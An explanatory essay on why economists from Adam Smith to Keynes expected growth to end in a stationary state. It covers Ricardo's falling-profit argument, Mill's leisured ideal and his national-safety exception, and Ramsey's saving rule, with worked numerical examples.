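# Forecasts that economic growth would end in a leisured stationary state

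## The forecast and its separate claims

From Adam Smith in the 1770s to John Maynard Keynes in the 1930s, leading economists expected economic growth to end. Most of them called the end point the stationary state, in which capital and population no longer grow. Smith thought most people would live poorly in it. John Stuart Mill, in 1848, and Keynes, in 1930, were more hopeful. They thought people who had enough might stop adding to their wealth and take further gains as free time.

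Keynes made the best-known numerical forecast. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), a short essay published early in the Great Depression, he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, and he suggested a working week of fifteen hours. Output has since grown about as much as he predicted. The blogger Stella (2026) reports in *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?* that American output per head in 2024 was 7.8 times the 1930 figure. Britain grew more slowly than most rich countries, but its output per person in 2011 was still a little over five times the 1931 level, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) in *The 15-Hour Week*. Working hours have fallen much less than Keynes suggested. The economist Benjamin Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced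 Technological Advance*, puts the average American workweek at 47 hours in 1930 and 38.5 in 2012.

Keynes's forecast contains at least five predictions. The usual verdict, that he was right about wealth and wrong about leisure, is a fair enough summary, but it reduces them to two.

### Capital, saving and patience

Capital is the stock of things that people use to produce other things, such as machines, buildings, vehicles and cleared land. Smith and his successors wrote "stock" and meant much the same. Accumulation means adding to that stock with income that could have been consumed. A baker who earns £50,000, lives on £45,000 and spends the rest on an oven has accumulated capital, unless the new oven only replaces one that has worn out.

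Keeping an economy's capital stock constant takes a good deal of output. Friedman estimates that wear and obsolescence of American capital equaled slightly under 10 percent of gross domestic product in 1929 and just under 16 percent in 2013. At the later rate, an economy could spend almost a sixth of its output on new equipment and buildings every year without adding to its capital. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, the economist Jörg Bibow (2024) describes Keynes's version of the stationary state as one in which investment continues but only replaces what wears out.

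Economic growth is a rise in what an economy produces, in total or per person. It can come from more workers, more capital or better methods. A stationary state rules out growth in the number of workers and the amount of capital but leaves room for better methods, so living standards could in principle keep rising. Mill stressed in *The Principles of Political Economy* that a stationary condition of capital and population "implies no stationary state of human ...". Inventions would then shorten labour, as he thought they should have been doing all along. He also saw that new methods create new uses for capital, so each improvement postpones the stationary state again.

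Arguments about when people stop working and saving for more rely mainly on two further ideas, marginal utility and satiation. Marginal utility is the benefit a person gets from one more unit of something. A household without a refrigerator gains a great deal from its first, something from a second, and very little from a third. Economists usually assume that marginal utility falls in this way as consumption rises but never quite reaches zero. Satiation is the stronger condition in which it reaches zero, so more consumption adds nothing the person wants. The difference matters because someone who still gains a little from consuming more may keep working and saving for it.

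The discount rate measures how much less someone values enjoyment for each year it is delayed. If a woman enjoys every day of holiday equally and would give up ten days this summer only for at least eleven next summer, her discount rate is 10 percent. A more patient person, who might accept ten days and a few hours, has a lower rate.

Saving depends on how this rate compares with the return on capital. Suppose savings earn 3 percent a year after inflation, and two people each expect to be about as well off next year as this year. The one who discounts at 1 percent gains by saving, while the one who discounts at 10 percent would rather spend the money now. If the return drops to half a percent, neither gains by saving, even though both still want more than they have.

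### Five claims

A person who expects growth to end in leisure and contentment has to believe all of the following:

- Returns on capital fall as capital piles up, until saving is no longer worth the trouble.
- People reach satiation, or come close enough to lose interest in having more.
- As work becomes more productive, people take the gain as free time.
- Net saving ends, so that investment only replaces worn-out capital.
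- People who stop accumulating keep their place, because those who go on do not displace them.

Writers have often assumed that falling returns would automatically bring net saving to an end. David Ricardo, the English economist who gave the argument its strictest form, tried to justify this assumption. In *On Profits*, a chapter of his 1817 treatise, he reasoned that a growing population must grow its food on poorer and poorer land, that wages must rise with the price of food, and that higher wages reduce profits. Saving would stop well before profits reached zero, he argued, because "no one accumulates but with a view to make his accumulation productive."

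Smith had also expected profits to fall, but he did not think that saving must slow down as a result. In the first book of *The Wealth of Nations*, he wrote that stock may "increase much faster than before" once profits are lower, because a large stock at a small profit usually grows by more than a small stock at a large one. For example, a fortune of £1 million that earns 3 percent yields £30,000 a year to reinvest, while £10,000 at 10 percent yields £1,000. Returns can therefore fall for a long time while accumulation speeds up, so a low rate of interest is poor evidence that the stationary state is near.

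Smith described how accumulation could also end without bringing general leisure. In a country that had acquired all the riches its soil, climate and situation allowed, competition for jobs would push wages down to what barely kept up the number of labourers. The owners of capital would fare better, but interest would be so low that only the very wealthiest could live on it. Everybody with a small or middling fortune would have to go into business, so almost every man would work. Smith thought Holland was already close to this condition, and he noted that it had become unfashionable there to be idle.

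Working time can also fall while people go on saving. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old British man in 2011 could expect 58 percent more waking hours outside paid work over his lifetime than his counterpart in 1931. Most of the extra hours come in retirement, which he has to save for during his working life. Crafts thinks it likely that this need to save helped keep the working week long. In a population of fixed size and income, retirees' spending would eventually cancel out workers' saving, so longer retirement alone does not give a whole country a reason to accumulate forever. But a country whose people want longer retirements needs a larger stock of assets to pay for them, and while it builds that stock, net saving continues even as working hours fall.

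People may also keep saving after they have more or less run out of wants that consumption can meet. Mill was puzzled that anyone should congratulate the rich on doubling their means of buying things that gave them "little or no pleasure except as representative of wealth". Keynes took his illustration from Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno*. A tailor comes to collect a debt of £2,000 from a professor, who offers to make it £4,000 if the tailor will wait another year. The tailor agrees, as he has every year before, and the professor explains that he will go on doubling the bill until he dies. The tailor never consumes what he saves, although the ordinary theory is that people save in order to consume later. No level of wealth would make him stop, because waiting another year always looks like a good bargain.

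Free time does not require satiation either. People who still want a larger house can choose to work less because they also want leisure. Satiated people, meanwhile, might keep working because they like to. Keynes allowed for this when he offered the fifteen-hour week as enough work to keep most people contented, since he assumed that "the old Adam" in them would want some.

Forecasters argued least for the claim that people who stop seeking more wealth can keep their place. Mill included it in his description of the best state for human nature, in which no one is poor, wants to be richer, or has to worry about being "thrust back" when others push ahead. He did not explain what would keep others from pushing ahead. A few lines later he conceded that a country must not fall much behind its neighbours in production and accumulation if it is to stay independent. Keynes expected that many people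 would still "blindly pursue wealth", and thought it enough that everyone else would no longer have to applaud them.

Whether a fixed amount of wealth is enough depends on what it can buy. Suppose two families own equal amounts of capital, and one stops adding to its capital while the other's grows by 2 percent a year. After a century, the first family is as rich as before, but its share of the total has fallen from a half to about an eighth. If both families only want to eat well, this does no harm. If they bid for the same land, or if the richer family can buy influence over the laws, the first family has lost something it may have needed. Even if all the other claims held for nearly everyone, the leisured majority could still lose land and political influence to the few who kept accumulating.

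### Forecast and ideal

The classical economists mostly expected the stationary state but did not want it. Luis Arenas Llopis (2025) observes in *La idea de “estado estacionario” en el pensamiento económico clásico* that they treated growth both as something to explain and as a goal of policy, even though they assumed it had a necessary limit. In a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *David Ricardo and the Happiness of a Country*, Ricardo wrote that a country is "most happy" when it is progressing rapidly. He considered low interest bad news because he saw it as a symptom that the stationary state was approaching.

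Mill accepted the forecast but rejected the judgement that the stationary state would be bad. He thought it would be, on the whole, a considerable improvement on the England he knew, and he hoped that people would choose it "long before necessity compels them to it." He expected it to bring leisure only if population growth was restrained and property was better distributed, and he suggested limiting what any one person could inherit. He doubted whether all the machinery yet invented had lightened anybody's day's work. Working hours stayed long in the decades after he wrote, but this does not refute him, because the reforms he asked for had not taken place. Evidence that people could not sustain such a state even with the reforms, or that they did not like it, would count against him.

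Keynes predicted something close to Mill's state and welcomed much of it, but he dreaded the adjustment for ordinary people who had no practice in being idle. His forecast assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. A world war began within ten years, and the growth arrived anyway. Bibow doubts that Keynes meant the fifteen-hour week to be the general norm by 2030, since the essay says people will need some work for "many ages to come" and describes a change that spreads gradually from group to group. On that reading, the predicted change is late or has stalled, and the many commentaries that put the date in their titles are a little unfair to him. But no record could contradict a forecast without a date, and the essay does give a hundred years for solving the economic problem.

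### Why the cause of the failure matters

Justin Holt (2024), in *A reappraisal of Keynes's "Economic possibilities for our grandchildren"*, a summary of Bibow's paper written for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists six explanations for why the predicted leisure has not arrived. People may prefer more consumption to more leisure, their hobbies may have become expensive, or they may care about their position relative to others. Work may have become more pleasant. Businesses keep developing new goods that people want. Inequality may also have left many people's basic needs unmet.

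Most of these explanations concern human tastes, or the skill of businesses in catering to them. If they are sufficient, the record is evidence about people, and only weak evidence about anything else that accumulates. A firm or an AI system need not enjoy company at the office or want a better kitchen, and one with limited aims might well stop accumulating once it had met them. The explanation from inequality does not depend on tastes. Friedman argues that the typical American family never received the eightfold gain, because a century of growth at the average rate from 1947 to 2012 would multiply median family income only about three and a half times. To the extent that he is right, the forecast of leisure has not yet had a proper test.

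The concern with relative position could belong under either taste or competition. A man who wants a bigger house than his neighbour's because he enjoys being ahead has a taste, which he might lose or might never have had. A couple who work long hours to outbid other families for one of the few houses near a good school may have no wish to be ahead of anyone, but they would lose the house if they worked less while the others did not. The same would be true of any bidder, whatever its tastes, if it needed something scarce that went to whoever had the most.

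## Falling profits and Mill's leisured stationary state

The classical economists thought that a shortage of good farmland would end growth. As capital grows, employers compete for workers and wages rise, so workers marry earlier and raise more children. To feed the extra people, farmers turn to worse land, and profits fall until saving stops. Smith had made parts of this argument. Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman, added the link from food to births, and Ricardo the link from land to profits. Mill accepted most of their account of how growth would end but disagreed about whether people should mind.

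### Smith and Malthus on wages

Smith believed that wages depend on how fast a country is getting richer and very little on how rich it already is. By his figures, a common labourer in the 1770s earned the equivalent of two shillings a day in New York and one shilling and sixpence in London, although England was much the richer country. The colonial population was doubling every twenty to twenty-five years, but employers still could not find enough workers because capital was growing even faster. He therefore expected wages to fall to the bare minimum once a country's capital stopped growing.

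Smith's example was China, which travellers since Marco Polo had described in almost the same terms for five hundred years, as a rich country whose labourers were poorer than the poorest in Europe. He thought China's laws and its neglect of foreign trade had stopped its growth before it reached the limit set by its soil and climate, and he doubted that any country had ever reached that limit. His evidence about wages at the end of growth therefore came from a country that he believed had stopped early.

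Smith had better evidence that profits fall as a country grows richer. England's maximum legal interest rate had fallen from 10 percent under Henry VIII to 5 percent under Queen Anne, and Smith thought the law had followed the market. He attributed the fall in profits to competition among owners of capital. Mill found this unconvincing. Competition in one trade lowers that trade's prices and so its profits, but if all prices fall together, every producer's costs fall as much as his receipts. Profits in general can fall only if labour becomes more expensive relative to what it produces, and Smith had not explained why that would happen.

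Malthus, in *An Essay on The Principle of Population* (1798), explained why workers would multiply whenever they could afford to. He took the American rate of growth, a doubling every twenty-five years, as the rate at which an unchecked population grows. He assumed, generously in his view, that Britain could raise its annual food output every twenty-five years by an amount equal to the entire harvest of his day. Starting from seven million people with just enough to eat, a century of unchecked growth would produce 112 million people and food for 35 million. Malthus expected scarcity to hold the population down throughout that century, so that it would never outgrow its food supply by 77 million.

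Malthus described a cycle in which population grows a little before the food supply does, so food that fed seven million people has to feed seven and a half or eight million. More labourers compete for work, wages fall, food becomes more expensive, and people put off marrying. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more workers and cultivate new land, until there is again as much food per person as at the start. People then marry earlier, and the cycle repeats. On this account, a rise in wages cannot last because it leads to population growth.

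Malthus thought the history of every people proved that population "does invariably increase where there are the means of subsistence". But a few pages earlier he had qualified this claim, writing that in all civilised nations a very great number of people put off marriage because they are afraid of losing their rank or their independence. If such fears can restrain births among people who are some way above hunger, they might also do so at a higher standard of living. Mill's hopes for the stationary state depend on this possibility.

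### How worse land lowers profits

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo built Malthus's tendency into his definition of the "natural price" of labour, the wage at which workers can support themselves and replace their numbers without increase or decrease. He had worked out the consequences for profits two years earlier, while Parliament was debating a Corn Bill to restrict grain imports. The historian of economics Giancarlo de Vivo (2015), in *David Ricardo’s An Essay on the Effects of a Low Price*, argues that Ricardo's position had a firmer and more original basis than anything the protectionists or the free traders had yet offered. A country that keeps out foreign grain has to feed its growing population from worse land at home, and Ricardo's theory implied that this would harm its manufacturers as well as its consumers.

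A small example shows how. Suppose that a team of ten labourers costs 60 quarters of grain a year in wages, the figure Ricardo also starts from. (A quarter was eight bushels.) The employer pays these wages before the harvest, and for simplicity they are his only capital. Land comes in four grades, each with room for one team. A team harvests 100 quarters on the best grade, and 90, 80 and 70 on the successively poorer ones.

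While there is good land to spare, the employer keeps 40 quarters on an outlay of 60, a profit of 67 percent. When a second team has to work the next grade of land, its employer keeps only 30. The first employer cannot keep making 40, because others would pay the landlord up to 10 quarters a year for the better field. The difference in yield between better and worse land goes to the landlord as rent, so every employer earns only the profit made on the worst land in use.

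| Yield of the worst land in use | Total harvest | Wages | Profits | Rent | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 67% |
| 90 | 190 | 120 | 60 | 10 | 50% |
| 80 | 270 | 180 | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| 70 | 340 | 240 | 40 | 60 | 17% |

If savers want a return of at least 20 percent for their trouble and risk, accumulation stops before the fourth grade of land is farmed. A team could grow more on that land than it eats, but nobody will pay for the team because the return would be only 17 percent.

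In the table, total profits rise with the second team, stay level with the third and would fall by a third with the fourth. *On Profits* contains a similar calculation, which qualifies Smith's observation that a large capital at a low rate of profit can grow faster than a small capital at a high one. Ricardo agreed that this holds for a time. But if £1 million earns 7 percent, and a further £100,000 brings the rate down to 6 percent, the owners' income falls from £70,000 to £66,000. People stop saving only when the rate itself is too low, so this fall in total income would not be enough to stop them. Whoever invests the extra £100,000 still earns £6,000 on it, and most of the loss falls on people who invested earlier.

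Landlords do best in the example, where their income rises from nothing to 60 quarters without any work on their part. The number of labourers quadruples, and each earns the same amount of grain throughout. Ricardo thought workers would end up slightly worse off. In a passage reprinted in the online Modern History Sourcebook, he wrote that money wages would rise with the price of necessities, but not by enough to buy as many comforts as before.

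Profits need not fall as steeply as in the example. In Ricardo's table, the yield of the worst land drops from 180 quarters to 140, but the profit on a farmer's capital of £3,000 falls only from 16 percent to 14.8. His labourers spend half their wages on things other than grain, and their wages are small compared with the farmer's capital, so dearer grain reduces profits less. Profit disappears only when grain costs five times its starting price. Ricardo said he had picked these figures at random to illustrate the principle. They show which way profits move, but not how long the fall would take.

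Suppose a better plough raises the yield of every grade of land by 25 percent. The fourth grade would produce 87.5 quarters instead of 70 and earn a profit of 46 percent, so accumulation starts again. If there are two further grades, which would have yielded 60 and 50 quarters with the old plough, they now yield 75 and 62.5, for profits of 25 percent and 4 percent. Farmers take up the fourth and fifth grades and stop before the sixth. They employ twenty more labourers, but wages are no higher than before the invention.

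Cheap food from abroad works in much the same way. Ricardo thought that a small, fertile country that freely imported grain could accumulate a lot of capital with little fall in profits, but that even moderate accumulation would sharply reduce profits in a country that had poor soil and barred foreign grain.

### Why the goal "flies before us"

Mill adopted this theory and examined the point at which saving stops. He wrote that every country has a minimum rate of profit at which people will save and invest. This minimum depends on how much they value the future compared with the present, and on how likely they are to lose their investment. He thought three or four percent encouraged saving in the England of his day as much as thirty or forty percent did in the Burmese Empire, or in England under King John. He expected the minimum to keep falling as property became safer and people more patient.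 In the land example, a fall in the minimum from 20 to 15 percent would bring the fourth grade of land into use without any invention. A patient country therefore reaches its stationary state later than an impatient one, and with more capital.

He added that even at zero profit people would save something for sickness, old age or their children's start in life. But they or their children would later spend this money, so such saving does little to increase a country's capital permanently. Lasting increases come mostly from people who save to become richer or to leave others richer, and they need a return.

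Mill thought that the rate of profit in England was within "a hand's breadth" of its minimum. British government debt paid a little over 3 percent, and he supposed that people would keep saving until the return, excluding insurance against risk, fell to 1 percent. He estimated, without calculating it, that this would take a small number of years if England stopped lending abroad, invented nothing new and wasted nothing on failed ventures. He did not expect profits to fall that far soon. He meant that people were saving so much that only constant new outlets for their savings kept profits up.

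Commercial crises were one check on the fall in profits. When safe investments pay badly, people listen to promoters of risky ones, and the crash that follows destroys enough capital for profits to recover. Mill thought this mattered, but less than some writers believed, because England's capital grew from one crisis to the next. Inventions and cheap imported food did more, for the reasons Ricardo gave, and so did the export of capital. Money that went abroad no longer pushed down profits at home, and much of it helped farmers overseas grow cheap grain for English workers, which allowed still more capital to be invested profitably in England. As long as new countries offered high returns, savers in old ones would send their money there well before profits at home fell to the true minimum.

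In the chapter of *Principles of Political Economy* on the consequences of low profits, Mill argued that rich countries were short of fertile land but had plenty of capital. He concluded that a government could borrow a large sum for public education or the recovery of Ireland and leave the country no poorer, because savers would soon replace the money or would otherwise have sent it abroad. He even thought that the railway mania of 1844 and 1845 had probably saved England from a worse fall in profits and a worse crisis.

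In the chapter of *Principles of Political Economy* on the stationary state, Mill wrote that the goal "flies before us", because inventions and foreign investment kept pushing it further off. In the same passage he called the stationary state impossible to avoid in the long run. He gave no reason why inventions should ever stop delaying it.

### Why Mill welcomed it

Mill criticized the Scottish economist J. R. M'Culloch, one of those who identified prosperity with growth, for measuring prosperity by the rate of profit. Since growth lowers profits, it would eventually end prosperity as M'Culloch measured it. Mill preferred to judge prosperity by how much a country produced and who received it. He thought people in the most advanced countries now needed better distribution more than further production.

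Mill also disliked what growth did to people and would do to the countryside. He was "not charmed" by the view that struggling to get on is the normal condition of human beings, and he considered the pushing and trampling of his own time a phase that some countries might have to pass through. He saw room for many more people but little reason to want them. He thought depth of thought and character required solitude, and he dreaded a world in which farmers had ploughed up every wild pasture and exterminated every animal that competed with people for food.

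Smith had argued that labourers in a stationary country would be poor, however rich the country was. He and his successors treated population growth as a constant, so wages could stay up only if capital kept growing too. Mill answered that people might limit births. He credited Malthus, despite Malthus's gloomy reputation, with opening the way to this more hopeful view by treating population as something people might control.

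In the land example, employers earn 33 percent when three teams are at work. If population stays fixed and savers put another 30 quarters into wages, employers compete for the same thirty labourers, a team's pay rises from 60 quarters to 70, and profit drops to 14 percent. With a minimum profit of 20 percent, saving would stop when pay reached about 67 quarters. Mill saw that growth ends whether population rises or stays fixed. But with a fixed population the workers keep their raise, whereas in Malthus's account they would have spent it on feeding more children.

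Mill thought a stationary economy might itself encourage people to have fewer children. When capital is growing fast, parents can assume their children will find work. If everyone could see that a new worker gets a job only by replacing an old one, prudence and public opinion might keep families small. He observed that the countries most careful about family size were often those where capital grew slowly. This is weak support, because both could have had a common cause, and he did not say which countries he meant.

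Mill suggested limiting what anyone could receive in gifts and inheritances to enough for "a moderate independence". People could keep whatever they earned, so there might still be great fortunes, but each would last only one lifetime. He expected the result to be a well-paid working class and many more people with leisure than in his own day, though he did not promise leisure for everyone. The leisured people were to "cultivate freely the graces of life" and set an example to classes in less favourable circumstances, so his stationary state still had classes, and some of them still did the harder work.

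Those workers were to benefit from inventions through shorter hours, which would also help to keep the economy stationary, although Mill did not put it this way. Suppose that saving has stopped with pay at 67 quarters and profits at 20 percent, and that the better plough then raises yields by a quarter. If the teams work the same hours for the same pay, profits rise to 50 percent and people start saving again. If they instead cut their hours by a fifth, from a six-day week to a little under five days, and keep their pay, the harvest is the same as before, profits stay at 20 percent, and nobody has a new reason to save. Mill did state the principle behind this, that inventions do not raise profits when labourers receive the whole benefit and keep it.

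Mill also noticed that cheaper goods create a difficulty, because they make saving easier and make some people willing to save for a lower return. If £500 a year buys the life that used to cost £1,000, someone who thought a private income was out of reach may decide to save for one. Inventions could therefore revive accumulation even among people who had taken their gains as free time, so his stationary state depends on people's wishes as well as on low returns.

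### The exception for national safety

Mill called the growth of production and accumulation a matter of comparative indifference, but immediately conceded that a country should not "fall much behind its neighbours" if it was to stay independent. He then returned to the distribution of property. He did not say how far behind counted as "much", or what would happen to his stationary state if the neighbours kept growing.

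The problem is serious because Mill hoped that people would choose to stop growing the economy before they had to. If returns had fallen too low everywhere, neighbouring countries would be stopping too, but a country that stops early by choice is likely to have neighbours that are still growing. Neighbours that start equally rich and grow at 2 percent a year will be 50 percent richer than that country after about twenty years and twice as rich after thirty-five.

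A country with a long lead could stop growing before its rivals did and wait until they came close, and England was perhaps in this position in 1848. A small country that has always relied on allies or mountains for its safety would lose little by stopping, because it could never have matched its neighbours. For a large country with rivals of about its own size, Mill's exception almost rules out stopping. Such a country could stop for good only if its rivals stopped too, or if wealth no longer mattered much for its defence.

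In Mill's defence, he required only that a country not fall much behind its neighbours, which is easier than keeping level with them. He also thought, in *Principles of Political Economy*, that European wars were by then mostly confined to distant possessions, so he may have considered the danger small. And if the people of a leisured country had used inventions to cut their hours by a fifth, they could return to the old hours in an emergency and produce a quarter more. That might make up for ten or twelve years of a rival's growth at 2 percent, but not for fifty.

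Mill's account of saving makes it unlikely that rival countries would all stop growing together. The minimum return that savers will accept differs from place to place, and he noted that Dutch capital had at least held steady in the previous century at a return of 2 percent. Countries with impatient savers would stop growing first. Those with the most patient savers would carry on, and if they were strong enough to be dangerous, the others would have to keep up with them whether or not they had enough. Mill also described the railway building of different nations as a sort of competition for the surplus capital of England and Holland, so a rich country whose savers had run out of good investments at home could end up equipping its rivals.

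Mill made this exception only for countries. He noticed that some people within a country save for less than the usual return, but remarked that they "merely step into the place of others" who overspend. This is a reasonable way to treat them in a theory of the country's total capital, but it leaves out who owns the capital after a few generations, which matters a good deal to a family that has decided it has enough.

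### Which premises failed

Great Britain now has more than nine times the seven million people Malthus took as his starting point, and they are far richer than people were in his day. The classical argument was wrong mainly about technology and birth rates.

None of these writers believed that invention had ended. *On Profits* describes the fall in profits as "happily checked at repeated intervals" by better machinery and farming. Ricardo mistakenly treated improvements as interruptions to a decline that would always resume. In the land example, yields must rise by 14 percent to keep profits at 33 percent when farmers move to the fourth grade, by another 17 percent for the fifth and by another 20 percent for the sixth. Improvement has to speed up because each grade yields ten quarters less than the last, and ten quarters is a larger share of a smaller yield. If yields fell by equal percentages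 from grade to grade, steady improvement would be enough. The theory doesn't establish whether invention can keep up, but for two centuries it has more than done so.

Mill had less excuse than Ricardo. He began the part of his book on progress by writing that human power over nature would grow without foreseeable limit. He marvelled at the electric telegraph and thought that science had hardly begun. He expected these advances to leave room for an "indefinite increase of capital and production". Five chapters later he called the stationary state an "irresistible necessity". These views are compatible if inventions eventually become too rare, or do too little to raise the return on capital, but he did not argue for either possibility.

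The premise of endless population growth failed differently. Mill adopted it only as a supposition and said he deplored it as a fact. Malthus and Ricardo relied on it much more, and the later fall in birth rates in rich countries contradicted them. But a fixed population would not have kept profits up. Mill's own case showed that when employers with more capital compete for the same workers, wages rise and profits fall, even if no new land is farmed. He overstated this effect by assuming that the extra capital would produce nothing more. It usually buys tools and machines that raise output somewhat, so profits fall more slowly than he thought. The fall in births helps explain why growth did not leave workers at subsistence, but the obvious explanation for why profits have not dwindled away as the theory implied is invention.

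Part of the classical argument still holds if production methods stay the same and something essential is in fixed supply. Each addition to capital then earns less than the one before, and whoever owns the scarce thing takes a growing share of the income. For Ricardo the scarce thing was farmland, but it could be anything that people need and cannot make more of. People who save for a return will stop while the return is still above zero, at a level that depends on their patience and on how safe their property is. Mill's 1 percent was only a guess at that level, and he had no method for working out how much a country should save before reaching it.

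## Ramsey's saving rule and Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), published eighty years after Mill's book, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how much a country should save. People in his theory stop saving because they have saved enough, whereas in Mill's they stop because the return has become too low. Keynes edited the journal that published the paper, and he gave Ramsey a short proof of its main result. Less than two years later, Keynes published his forecast that people might solve their economic problem within a century.

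### Bliss

Ramsey treated a country much like a single family that never dies. The family's net enjoyment is the pleasure it gets from consuming minus the displeasure of working. With more capital it can consume more or work less, so its enjoyment rises as it saves. Ramsey thought this rise might stop because extra capital no longer added to income or leisure, or because people had reached the highest enjoyment they were capable of. Enjoyment might also keep rising forever by smaller and smaller amounts, approaching a limit without reaching it. In each case he called the highest rate of enjoyment the economy could reach or approach "Bliss".

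Ramsey assumed that enjoyment has a ceiling because he thought economic causes alone could give people only a finite amount of it. He offered no evidence for this assumption, though his method depended on it. He wanted to add up enjoyment over an endless future and give every year equal weight, but such a sum is usually infinite, so it can't be used to compare plans. The economist Partha Dasgupta explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) that Ramsey avoided this problem by adding up the shortfalls from Bliss, his name for the ceiling. If the country approaches Bliss fast enough, the total shortfall is finite, and the best plan is the one that makes it smallest. Ramsey therefore had a mathematical reason to assume a ceiling whether or not people have one, so his paper is weak evidence that they would ever have enough.

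### A family on £500 a year

Ramsey's rule for how much to save is:

saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − present enjoyment

Keynes gave a short proof of the rule. Suppose a family saves £300 a year and is thinking of spending £1 more this year. It would gain the enjoyment the pound buys, but it would need an extra three-hundredth of a year to finish saving the £300, so it would reach every later stage, including Bliss, about a day late. It would therefore lose the difference between a day's enjoyment at Bliss and a day's enjoyment at its present level. If the gain is larger than the loss, the family should spend more now, and if it is smaller, the family should save more. Under the best plan the two are equal, and multiplying both by the amount saved each year gives the rule.

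Ramsey illustrated the rule with an invented scale of enjoyment:

| Yearly spending | Enjoyment |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 (Bliss) |

Ramsey calculated that a family with an income of £500 should save about £300 and live on £200. At £200 its enjoyment is 3, which is 5 short of Bliss, and he estimated that spending another pound would add a sixtieth of a unit. This satisfies his rule that the amount saved, multiplied by the enjoyment from spending another pound, should equal the shortfall from Bliss: 300 × 1/60 = 8 − 3. If the family instead spent £300 and saved £200, another pound of spending would add a three-hundredth of a unit, but the resulting delay in reaching Bliss would take away a fiftieth, so the family would be spending far too much.

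Ramsey admitted that saving three-fifths of one's income was far more than anyone would normally suggest. His numbers were only an illustration, but more recent ones also give high saving rates. Dasgupta applies the theory to a simple economy with a 5 percent return on capital, using assumptions from three economists' work on climate change. William Nordhaus's assumptions imply that a country should save 40 percent of its output, William Cline's imply 67 percent, and Nicholas Stern's imply 98 percent, which Dasgupta calls outlandish. In this example, Nordhaus's and Stern's assumptions differ only in the rate at which they discount future well-being, which is 3 percent a year for Nordhaus and 0.1 percent for Stern.

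The rate of interest does not appear in the rule. A family with £500 should save £300 whether its savings earn 5 percent or 1 percent, as long as they earn something. The interest rate affects only how quickly the family approaches Bliss. If the family follows the rule, the marginal utility of its spending falls each year at the rate of interest. At 5 percent, a family that starts by living on £200 would be spending between £1,000 and £2,000 after 56 years, and between £2,000 and £5,000 after 78. At 2.5 percent, each stage would take twice as long. Low returns therefore slow these savers' progress but do not make them stop saving, whereas in Mill's theory they would.

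Even if enjoyment has a ceiling, people may never stop saving. Suppose that every time a family doubles its spending, it halves the distance between its enjoyment and the ceiling, which Ramsey called Bliss. By Ramsey's rule, this family should always save exactly as much as it spends, however rich it becomes. If it lives on capital that earns a steady 5 percent, its spending will grow by 2.5 percent a year forever. Saving ends only if people can reach the ceiling with a finite fortune, as in Ramsey's table, or if more capital stops producing anything. Saying that extra spending adds little to a billionaire's happiness is therefore not enough to show that he should stop saving.

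### Ramsey's assumptions

Ramsey stated most of his assumptions on his first two pages:

- The community lasts forever, and its numbers, its capacity for enjoyment and its dislike of work never change.
- People can measure enjoyment and sacrifice at different times separately and add them up.
- Enjoyment counts equally whenever it comes, so the discount rate is zero.
- Nobody invents anything new, except for improvements that a given amount of capital would predictably bring.
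- The division of goods and work among people depends only on the totals, and differences between kinds of goods and kinds of work do not matter.
- Other countries are in a stable condition.
- Later generations keep the same motives, so they do not squander what they inherit, and no disaster destroys it.

Ramsey thought the most serious omission was the risk of wars and earthquakes, which can destroy savings as well as the interest on them. He also noted that a growing population would have to save even more. He assumed that other countries never change, which let him treat foreign trade as part of the fixed conditions of production. This assumption also removes the need for Mill's exception for national safety, because a country has no reason to keep up with neighbours that stay the same.

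Inventions could raise or lower the amount a family should save. They make income easier to earn, which is a reason to save less now. But they also give people new needs, and Ramsey remarked that inventions might put Bliss higher than it appears at present. Suppose new goods raise Bliss in his table from 8 to 9, with everything else unchanged. The family on £500 should then save about £324 instead of £300. The change is much greater for a family that spends £5,000 and had stopped saving because it was at Bliss. It is now below Bliss and should start saving again. Inventions could therefore postpone the end of growth in Ramsey's theory by giving people more to want, even if enjoyment has a ceiling at any given time, whereas in Mill's theory they postpone it by raising the return on capital.

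Ramsey called discounting future enjoyment "ethically indefensible" and put it down to a weak imagination. Even a low discount rate makes a large difference over the periods he had in mind. At 0.7 percent a year, an enjoyment counts for half as much if it comes a century later. In the second half of the paper he worked out what people who do discount would do. They save while the return on capital is above their discount rate, and they run down their capital when it is below. If everyone has the same discount rate, and the return falls to that rate before they reach Bliss, saving stops there, though people still want more than they have. This gives an exact meaning to the part of Mill's minimum rate of profit that depends on patience. (If families differ, Ramsey found, the thrifty end in Bliss and the improvident at bare subsistence.)

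Ramsey does not seem to have shared his savers' patience. In an earlier talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge discussion society, he had discounted the future. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), Dasgupta reports an explanation he finds entirely convincing, that the talk described Ramsey's personal attitude and the paper described the proper attitude for public decisions. If so, the paper describes how a conscientious government should save. A forecast would also need evidence that governments or families behave this way, and Ramsey did not claim to have any.

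*Ramsey's theory of National Saving* (Gaspard, 2003) reports that Ramsey's paper convinced few Cambridge economists of the 1930s and that the profession forgot it for about thirty-five years. Keynes was an exception. In his obituary of Ramsey, who died in January 1930 aged 26, he ranked the paper among the most remarkable contributions ever made to mathematical economics.

### Compound growth

*Revisiting Keynes*, Pecchi and Piga's collection of economists' essays on Keynes's forecast, dates its first version to early 1928, months before Ramsey's paper came out. Keynes gave it as a talk to student societies, then revised it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930. The published text refers to "our destination of economic bliss" but does not mention Ramsey. In *Janeway on Ramsey and Keynes*, an exchange between the economists Lance Taylor and Janeway, Taylor finds little textual evidence of a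 connection, though he thinks Keynes's forecast is consistent with an economy at Bliss. Keynes and Ramsey talked often, so either could have got the idea from the other.

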